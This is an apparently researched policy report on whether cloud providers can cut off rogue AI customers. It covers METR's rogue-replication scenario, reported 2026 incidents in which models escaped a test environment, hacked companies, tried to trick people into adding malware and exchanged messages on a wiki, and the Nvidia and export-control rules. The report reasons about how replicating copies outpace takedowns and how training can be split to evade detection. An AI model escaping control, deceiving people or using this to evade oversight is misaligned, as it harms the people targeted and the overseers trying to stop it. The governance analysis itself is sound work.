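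One episode suggests a provider may hesitate more when the customer has nowhere else to go. The Greek company Harica was one of only two issuers of security certificates for dark-web sites. In May 2023 it said it would revoke the forum's certificates, then postponed the decision a day later, partly because the forum had so few alternatives. When there are few providers, each refusal is more effective, but the last one left also has a stronger reason to wait for the police or a court.

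The forum's owner could rebuild it because he had kept the data and was willing to do the work. Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one provider after another are unlikely to achieve much unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain a site, for instance by arresting them.

### One host and a fifth of Solana

Decentralized networks can also depend heavily on one host. In 2022 the German cloud company Hetzner blocked all activity of the Solana blockchain on its servers. According to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*, this took offline more than 1,000 validators with 22% of Solana's stake, the tokens that determine how much each validator's vote counts. Each operator then had to find another host.

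Solana needs validators with two-thirds of the stake to agree on new blocks. It could continue without Hetzner's customers because they held less than a third. If they had held a little more than a third, Hetzner's decision would have halted the network. Akash, a compute network, plans to move its orders and payments to Solana. After that move, a halt would prevent customers from placing new orders until enough validators returned, but it would not switch off any GPUs.

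### Services that expect to lose their hosts

In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 sites that attack other websites for a fee, and in May 2023 they seized 13 more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the first group came back, in a median of one day, and all of the second group came back, in a median of two days. The operators often needed only a new address, which was easier than moving to new servers would have been.

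The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. The first round of seizures cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. The second round had little effect on attacks.

Some hosting companies knowingly serve criminals. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the records of one such company, MaxiDed, after Dutch and Thai police shut it down in 2018. MaxiDed worked much like a rental marketplace. Merchants listed servers that belonged to 394 ordinary hosting companies, usually without a reseller agreement, and MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Half of the servers it sold for abusive purposes came from 15 of those hosting companies, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others.

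MaxiDed offered far more servers than its customers wanted. They bought only about 20% of the packages that allowed abuse, and paid 40% to 54% more for them than for similar packages that didn't. Customers paid in advance and lost their money if the real host closed the server, so most rented for short periods. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years but made less than $280,000 in profit. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that the best ways to stop such a company are to raise its costs, since its margins are thin, or to take down its platform.

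Hosts that own their data centers are easier to pressure because moving the machines is slow and expensive (Arnold, 2025, *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*). After a 2020 raid, one such host in the Netherlands removed most of the malware and phishing from its network and has since mainly hosted pirated material. Most of the criminal hosts that Arnold's organization, Spamhaus, tracks now get their servers, connections and premises from several companies, so removing one supplier rarely ends the business.

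Governments can take months to respond to such a move. On July 20, 2025, the security company Silent Push detected that Aeza, a Russian host under US sanctions, had started moving its internet addresses to a company called Hypercore. The US and UK sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza four months later, on November 19, according to Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers*.

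### Moving an AI model to another provider

To start again, an AI customer needs a copy of its model and suitable chips. Someone who uses an open-weight model can download it again from public websites. A company with its own model, or a thief with a stolen one, must have stored a copy somewhere the provider can't reach. Without one, the customer could lose more than Parler did when its older posts disappeared.

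The table shows how long the transfer would take at full speed. The third row uses Nesov's guess about the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, at 8 bits per parameter. The last row assumes 12 bytes per parameter, because an unfinished training run must save several numbers for each parameter.

| What the customer moves | Size, GB | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
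| Model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 1,000 | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Model with 3.6 trillion 8-bit parameters | 3,600 | 48 minutes | 8 hours |
| Unfinished training run, a trillion parameters | 12,000 | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |

Finding chips usually takes longer. Parler needed five weeks to get back online, even though it could run on ordinary servers, which thousands of companies rent out. Running Kimi K3 takes one to four nodes of data center GPUs. A persistent customer could probably find that many within days, even in the shortage of early 2026, but a company that needs hundreds of thousands of GPUs would have to wait months.

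For a customer who keeps moving, the result depends on how quickly each new provider acts:

share of time offline = *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

If a customer needs time *m* to move, and the model then runs for time *k* before the next provider closes the account, the model is offline for *m*/(*m* + *k*) of the time. Suppose a move takes two days. If each provider takes a month to notice the customer and act, the model is offline only 6% of the time. With one cutoff every 12 days, the pace of the campaign against Kiwi Farms, it is offline 17% of the time. If providers act within a day, this rises to 67%. A few alert providers can therefore keep a customer offline more effectively than many slow ones, as long as the customer can't avoid them.

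The chip shortage should also make it harder for a host like MaxiDed to offer GPUs. Merchants had plenty of unsold servers in the ordinary hosting market, but a company with a waiting list for its GPUs gains little by accepting a suspicious customer. The customer also risks more money. MaxiDed's revenue works out to a few hundred dollars per server order, while a node of eight H100s costs about $13,500 a month at the March 2026 contract price. A customer who pays a month ahead and is cut off on the second day loses nearly all of that money. If the shortage ends, a host that tolerates abuse will find suppliers much more easily.

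AI customers who run a model for private use are also better off than these websites because they have no audience to lose. Kiwi Farms and the attack sites lost much of their activity because casual users stopped visiting, and a company that sells access to a model would have the same problem. A privately used model can do everything it did before once it is running on a new node.

### METR's argument about rogue replication

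In 2024 the research group METR examined what would happen if AI systems could obtain computing power and copy themselves without anyone's permission. In its scenario, a capable model gets out of its developer's control, for example through theft. Copies of it earn money, legally or by crime, and use it to rent or buy computing power for more copies, which can do the same. METR was mainly concerned about populations of copies running on the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which it thought could be hard for the authorities to shut down.

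METR found no decisive barrier to a population of that size. It calculated that AI systems with 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That would be enough to rent 10,000 H100s, which cost about $206 million a year at $2.35 an hour each. At the rate Lambda measured with Kimi K3, those GPUs could run about 8,800 sessions at once. METR's researchers also thought capable systems could probably hide most of their machines, but they disagreed about how seriously to take the overall scenario.

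Sceptics reply that payments for computing power are easier to stop than the crimes that would fund them, and that a larger population is easier to find because it does more that people can notice. Researchers who worry about the scenario point out that stopping the payments would mean controlling who rents or buys eight-GPU machines worldwide, which would be very difficult.

The GPU market in 2026 offers some evidence for each side. Renting 10,000 H100e would take about two-thirds of the neoclouds' estimated spare capacity in a month, so a rogue population would have to grow slowly, pay well above the usual price or find chips elsewhere. Pearl's mining boom shows that enough money can attract GPUs quickly, but most of those were gaming cards poorly suited to large models. Rents on Vast.ai also jumped during the boom. An AI population that grew as quickly might raise rents noticeably too,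 though higher rents alone would not identify the customers responsible.

The size of the model matters too. A model that takes 5,000 GB would need at least eight H100 nodes or three B300 nodes just to hold its parameters. That makes each copy more expensive and easier to notice, and it rules out most small sites. Smaller models with the same abilities would remove these obstacles.

### The debate after the incidents of 2026

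METR was writing about future systems, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that more cases followed in August. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had engaged in "potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations" during its tests. The models had tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. OpenAI reported another case of its models hacking companies.

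Several researchers now describe something close to METR's scenario. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, says an AI system might contact a cloud company and arrange to run on its machines. The system's developer could then no longer turn it off, and whoever was paying for the machines might not know it was there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and called on the industry to slow down.

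Other experts blame the people who ran the tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents had done exactly what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, attributed the Hugging Face break-in to negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

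Misra and Guerrero-Saade may well be right about the causes, but their explanation is only partly reassuring. An agent with no wish to escape could still rent a machine if it followed its instructions too zealously and renting helped it finish a task. Better test environments would prevent many such cases at careful companies, but they wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded or stolen.

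Aguirre's claim is too strong. The owner of the new machines can still switch them off, even if the AI system's developer cannot. But the owner has to know that the system is there, and OpenAI's agents have already done things their developer did not expect. In a separate incident, they exchanged messages through a public wiki, so closing one agent's account might not cut the others off from what it had found. Still, no model in these incidents rented or seized computing power to keep itself running. The incidents are evidence that current models have some of the skills METR described, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would use them to build a lasting population.

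### Results for the three targets

If one supplier cuts off a large company, the company has to reduce its service and delay its plans. If all its main suppliers did so, most of the service would stop for months, and the company would lose users to competitors, along with the income that pays for its other contracts. Anthropic's commitments to Nscale and Lambda alone come to about $80 billion. A long cutoff could therefore end the business, though the models would still exist and somebody might buy them. A large company also has known executives and bank accounts, so a government can add a court order to stop it from starting again elsewhere.

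When a provider cuts off someone running a downloaded or stolen model, that person loses a few hours or days and perhaps some prepaid rent. The cutoff only delays them unless they give up or the police find them, and the provider's records of payments and connections may help the police more than the cutoff does. Someone training a model is worse off, because training takes many nodes for months. Repeated cutoffs would probably force them to accept a smaller model or finish much later.

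Against an AI system without permission to run, termination can end the activity if every copy is on one provider's machines and the provider finds them all. Once there are copies elsewhere, closing an account removes only some of them, and the population shrinks only if providers remove copies faster than the system can replace them. On average, each copy leaves

*s* ÷ *d*

successors, where *s* is the number of days it runs before somebody shuts it down and *d* is the number of days it needs to pay for another copy. The population grows if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

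For example, a copy of Kimi K3 on Hyperstack's 32 H100s costs $1,536 a day. If it earns $3,000 a day and providers demand a month's rent in advance, it needs about 32 days to save the $46,000 for a second copy. If providers found each copy after 20 days, it would leave about 0.6 successors, and the population would shrink. If they took 60 days, it would leave almost two. A system that breaks into machines doesn't have to save anything, so *d* might be a few hours, and the machines' owners would have to find each copy faster than that.

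## Chip allocation and customer checks that reach small providers

Persuading companies one at a time to refuse a customer is slow. Volunteers campaigning against Kiwi Farms spent 16 months winning over 42 providers. But Nvidia or a government can influence many small GPU clouds at once, because most of them buy their chips from Nvidia and all of them are subject to some country's laws. In November 2026, both Nvidia and the US government tried this to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they can't buy.

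### Nvidia's conditions on neoclouds

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia was telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026), Nvidia issued no official document, and its sales staff and regional offices passed the condition on orally. It applied to all customers, not only to data centers in Asia.

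Companies that sell Nvidia's chips reportedly soon went further, telling neoclouds that they would not supply GPUs if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report of November 26, which relied on two people familiar with the matter.

Neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates them any chips, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) summarizes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center they were for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements.

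Neoclouds have strong reasons to comply. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches which cloud companies get chips. Many neoclouds also depend on Nvidia's money. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for businesses that buy its chips. Nvidia may spend $32 billion on neoclouds' services, but according to Faisal, a neocloud gets its share only after it has found financing, installed the equipment and won Nvidia's approval.

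Fifty providers that decide independently are unlikely to all refuse a customer who goes from one to the next, but if Nvidia makes refusal a condition of supply, most of them may refuse. The events of November show how quickly such a condition can tighten. At least among some sellers, it went from a cap of about half to a complete ban in just over three weeks.

However, Nvidia and its sellers have used this power only against Chinese companies, a group that is easy to describe. A salesperson can't usefully tell a neocloud not to rent to whoever is running a stolen model. The customer lists are also limited, because neoclouds draw them up before the chips arrive. They mostly name tenants with long contracts and won't include someone who opens an account a year later and pays by the hour. If a tenant is a reseller or an inference provider, the list may also leave out the people who use the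 machines.

### Installed and resold chips

Once a neocloud has bought and installed its chips, it runs the machines, though Nvidia can still threaten to withhold the next delivery. A company that plans to double its fleet will take that threat seriously, but a small cloud that has stopped growing has much less to lose, as does a person renting out gaming cards bought in a shop.

Controls on new chips cover a growing share of the world's supply, which roughly tripled during 2025. If supply kept tripling each year and nobody retired old chips, those already in use would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. That would matter to a company that needs a million H100 equivalents (H100e), but hardly to someone running Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which is less than two millionths of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

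Chips can also change owners without Nvidia's involvement. According to Stan, thousands of B300s went up for resale after the US announced its new rule, many of them originally bought for data centers serving Chinese companies. Five thousand B300s would equal about 11,000 H100e, not far below the 15,000 H100e that neoclouds might have free in a month. If the new owners rent them out by the hour, a customer cut off by its provider could have noticeably more machines to choose from.

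The market was already loosening. According to Faisal, a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, about 7% less than a month earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that has tested the assumption of endless demand. Excluding one group of renters leaves more machines for everyone else, including people whom other providers have turned away. A surplus also weakens Nvidia's threat, because a neocloud that can buy unused servers from another company doesn't need Nvidia's approval.

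Nvidia may not want to press neoclouds much harder. Tunguz argues that putting pressure on them makes Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers. When Nvidia tightened its financing terms, the share of its data center products bought by neoclouds and AI laboratories fell by only about one percentage point. That is weak evidence that Nvidia is reluctant to press them, but it does have a conflict of interest. If Nvidia did drive small clouds out of business, termination would be more effective because fewer providers would have to refuse a customer.

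### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years US export law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Singapore that it could not import without a license.

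The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the bureau had collected public comments. The bureau filed it on November 16, it took effect on November 19, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

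The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world that provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than this to these companies. The bureau decides on license applications case by case.

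Unlike Nvidia's conditions, the rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center starts serving such companies above the limit after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a license, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so the stated penalty is again the loss of future chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier services could be challenged.

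Under the rule, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers thoroughly, which takes much more than checking an email address and a credit card. They have to identify direct and indirect owners, because a Chinese company might rent through a subsidiary in another country, and a cloud that checked only the name on the contract would miss this.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, don't need a license. ByteDance, which rents Nvidia chips abroad, might therefore keep some of its capacity. But the same GPUs can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within a day, so a provider that relies on this exemption needs some way to tell the two uses apart.

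Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to clouds in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the clouds' customers are, because the bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A US hyperscaler can therefore expand in Singapore more easily than a local neocloud can, which may reduce the number of independent providers there. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites.

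### What fits under 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A data center can therefore provide up to 94 eight-GPU nodes without a license, or about 42 if they use B200s. The table compares these limits with the requirements of some typical AI jobs.

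| Job | H100e | Multiple of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of Kimi K3, compressed | 8 | 0.01 |
| One copy of Kimi K3 on H100s | 32 | 0.04 |
| Training Mistral Large 4 (about 4,000 GPUs) | 4,000–9,100 | 5–12 |
| The rogue population METR worried about | 10,000 | 13 |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,500 | 43 |

The limit, equivalent to about 760 H100s, would catch a Chinese company training a frontier-class model in one place, but would let the same company run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would perform only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Nvidia's 50% condition is stricter than the law for a cloud with fewer than about 1,500 H100s, because half of the cloud's fleet is below the legal limit. A cloud with fewer than 760 can't exceed the limit, so the rule gives it little reason to investigate any customer.

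A company could try to rent just under the limit in 43 data centers and train across them. The rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This definition clearly covers a provider that runs several sites as one cluster, but it is less clear whether it covers unrelated data centers that a customer has connected with its own software, as the participants in the Covenant-72B run did. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up sites to be among the main subjects of comments on the rule.

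Better training methods will also let developers do more with the same hardware. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year, which would mean the same computing power achieves five times as much after a year. At that rate, a 43-fold gap would close in a little over two years. A data center just below the limit could then train, in 90 days, a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ operations now.

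None of this would help much against a runaway AI system. The rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover an AI system renting in the name of a US company, however many machines it rents, or an American with a stolen model. The ownership checks might still expose a front company created by an AI system, since the company would have no real owners to name, but only at clouds large enough to bother with the checks.

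### Earlier proposals for customer checks

An earlier US proposal would have reached smaller customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check had no minimum size, so it would have covered a foreigner renting one node from a small US neocloud. Americans would have been exempt, but providers would still have needed some information from every customer to tell who was foreign. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

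California's SB 1047 came closer to regulating shutdowns directly. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train one of the most expensive models, and to be able to promptly shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Even if he had signed it, the clause would have missed most small providers. It applied only to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, and most neoclouds probably had nothing that big on one site at the end of 2025. It would also have added little at the clusters it did cover, because providers can already switch off a tenant. It would mainly have made them prepare a procedure and keep records, which is useful when a tenant has thousands of machines and a contract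 that takes months to cancel.

The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have introduced worldwide chip licensing and controlled exports of some models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and removes the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

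The US government still requires customer checks as a condition of some chip sales. Under a January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The government can impose this condition on a foreign cloud it could not otherwise regulate, because the cloud needs the license.

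Congress has considered going further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly instead of relying on its power over the chips. A bill was pending in the Senate when the November rule came out, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

### Detecting a job split among providers

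Any rule that applies only above a certain size gives customers a reason to stay below that size. Banks have the same problem with people who divide a large deposit into many small ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call the AI equivalent "compute structuring" and describe three forms. A developer can train a model in stages, moving the partly trained model from one account to the next; train it in several places at once and exchange updates; or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

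Like Heim and colleagues' scheme, their method relies on records that cloud providers mostly have already, and it doesn't need the customer's code or data. It works in two stages:

1. The provider compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between nodes. If the job exceeds all three, or the customer declares it as training, it counts as training. If it exceeds one or two, it counts as potential training.
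2. An investigator adds up each customer's suspicious jobs across accounts and providers. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

For a law that applies at 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ in the first stage, so that the pieces of a split run still show up. They set the speed limit in the second stage so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. By that time, they argue, the model would be far behind the best ones. If the run has to take at least four years, the limit is

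10²⁶ ÷ 126 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

which is the rated 16-bit speed of about 800 H100s, close to the 760 in the export rule. A developer using 32,500 H100s would have to hide all but about 2.5% of them to stay below it. The method can therefore tolerate some providers that don't report, as long as the rest know that they are dealing with the same customer.

Disguising a training job is difficult for a related reason. A customer can add fake traffic or useless calculations, but this only raises the measurements, because the job still has to do the calculations that training requires.

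Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions. They did not test the method on real jobs or measure its error rates, and they note that public records of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. They prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and think this is acceptable because few companies work at this scale.

But the number of false alarms could be large. A customer who rents 130 H100s for 90 days passes the limit of 10²⁴ operations at the chips' rated speed, whatever the chips are doing. That customer would only enter the first stage's "potential training" group, but anyone using more than about 800 H100s at once would go straight to inspection. Many companies need that many just to run models for their users. Inspectors could probably clear most of these companies quickly, but someone would have to pay for the inspections.

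The method also depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How well it fits the market of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | Roughly true for a whole run, but not for the pieces of one |
| Providers can measure jobs without reading them | Mostly true, even on encrypted machines |
| Providers know who their customers are | Doubtful for small customers, and some marketplaces ask them for little identification |
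| Providers share reports with each other or a regulator | Seferis and Fist say only partly |
| Developers want to finish within about 18 months | Very likely for companies, less so for someone patient |

Seferis and Fist write that the exact number of providers isn't important. That is reasonable if all of them report, because a computer can add up fifty reports as easily as ten. But getting fifty companies in a dozen countries to agree is much harder. The third assumption is the most fragile, because the second stage adds up jobs by customer. A developer who rents through 43 front companies would look like 43 modest customers unless somebody discovers the common owner. The ownership checks in the export rule would help if they applied to more than one group of foreign companies.

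The other weakness, which Seferis and Fist acknowledge, is progress in scattered training. The experiments they relied on used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, and had cut communication about 500-fold. They thought even a 1,000-fold cut would leave enough traffic to detect. Covenant-72B has since achieved a cut of about 4,400-fold on a model 72 times as large as the largest in those experiments.

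The effect depends on where the regulator sets the limit for data exchange. Seferis and Fist propose multiplying the size of the model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a model with 671 billion 32-bit parameters and 235,000 updates, the product is about 630,000 terabytes. If the limit were 1,000 times lower, or 630 terabytes, participants using Covenant's methods would escape notice, because each would send only about 140 terabytes. A limit 10,000 times lower, or 63 terabytes, would catch them. But 63 terabytes over 90 days averages about 65 megabits per second, close to a typical home upload speed, and many ordinary businesses exchange that much between two clouds when they back up their data.

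The method is therefore promising against a large company that tries to hide a training run, if regulators keep adjusting the limits. It can't find someone running one copy of a downloaded model, because that takes only 8 to 32 H100e, far below every limit the method uses except perhaps the one on the speed of the links between nodes. Seferis and Fist also point out that removing the safety training from an open-weight model takes very little computing power, so a dangerous version could appear without any job large enough to notice.

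### Privacy, foreign chips and the cost to small clouds

Shared reports would show a regulator, and perhaps competitors, how much computing power each company uses and when it starts a large training run. Seferis and Fist reply that providers could report a code for each customer instead of a name. That protects honest customers from casual curiosity, but every provider has to use the same code for a given customer, so somebody must hold a list matching codes to names. This central list would need much better protection than Nanos and colleagues found for customer information at some neoclouds.

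Critics also worry that controls will push customers toward chips that the US can't influence. A Chinese developer that moves from a rented Nvidia cluster in Malaysia to Huawei chips at home is beyond the reach of Nvidia, US export law and any foreign cloud. China has also threatened countermeasures, Stan reports. Supporters of the controls can answer that Huawei's supply is limited, since Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Both replies concern the race between the US and China. Each developer that moves out of reach still reduces the ability to switch off a dangerous AI system wherever it runs.

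The most immediate objection is the cost to small clouds. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction to Nvidia's 51% condition: "It will definitely hurt business." The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the export rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Faisal. That would be 10% to 14% of sales at the pace of the quarter to October 2026. Nebius's shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave's fell 19.9% in the second half of November. But Nvidia announced its results and its chief executive briefly resigned that same month, so the rule may not explain all of the fall.

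Customer checks take up a larger share of a small cloud's revenue because each customer pays it less. Suppose a proper review of a customer's ownership costs $500. Vast.ai earns roughly $70 a month from its average paying customer, so one review would use up about seven months of revenue. For a customer renting a node of eight H100s at about $13,500 a month, the same review costs less than 4% of the first month's rent. A rule that applied only to customers renting at least one full node could therefore spare hobbyists and students while still covering nearly everyone able to run a model like Kimi K3. Customers could try to avoid the rule by renting half a node from each of two clouds, but a large model runs badly when it is split between buildings.

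Such a rule would still miss false identities and break-ins, and it would work only in countries that adopted it. Ball doubts that governments can oversee AI at this level, because new abilities spread quickly to small users whose activities governments can hardly see. He would concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, which are easy to find, and use their discoveries to anticipate what many others will soon be able to do. That would give the authorities some time to prepare, but Ball estimates that an expensive ability becomes about ten times cheaper within 12 months.
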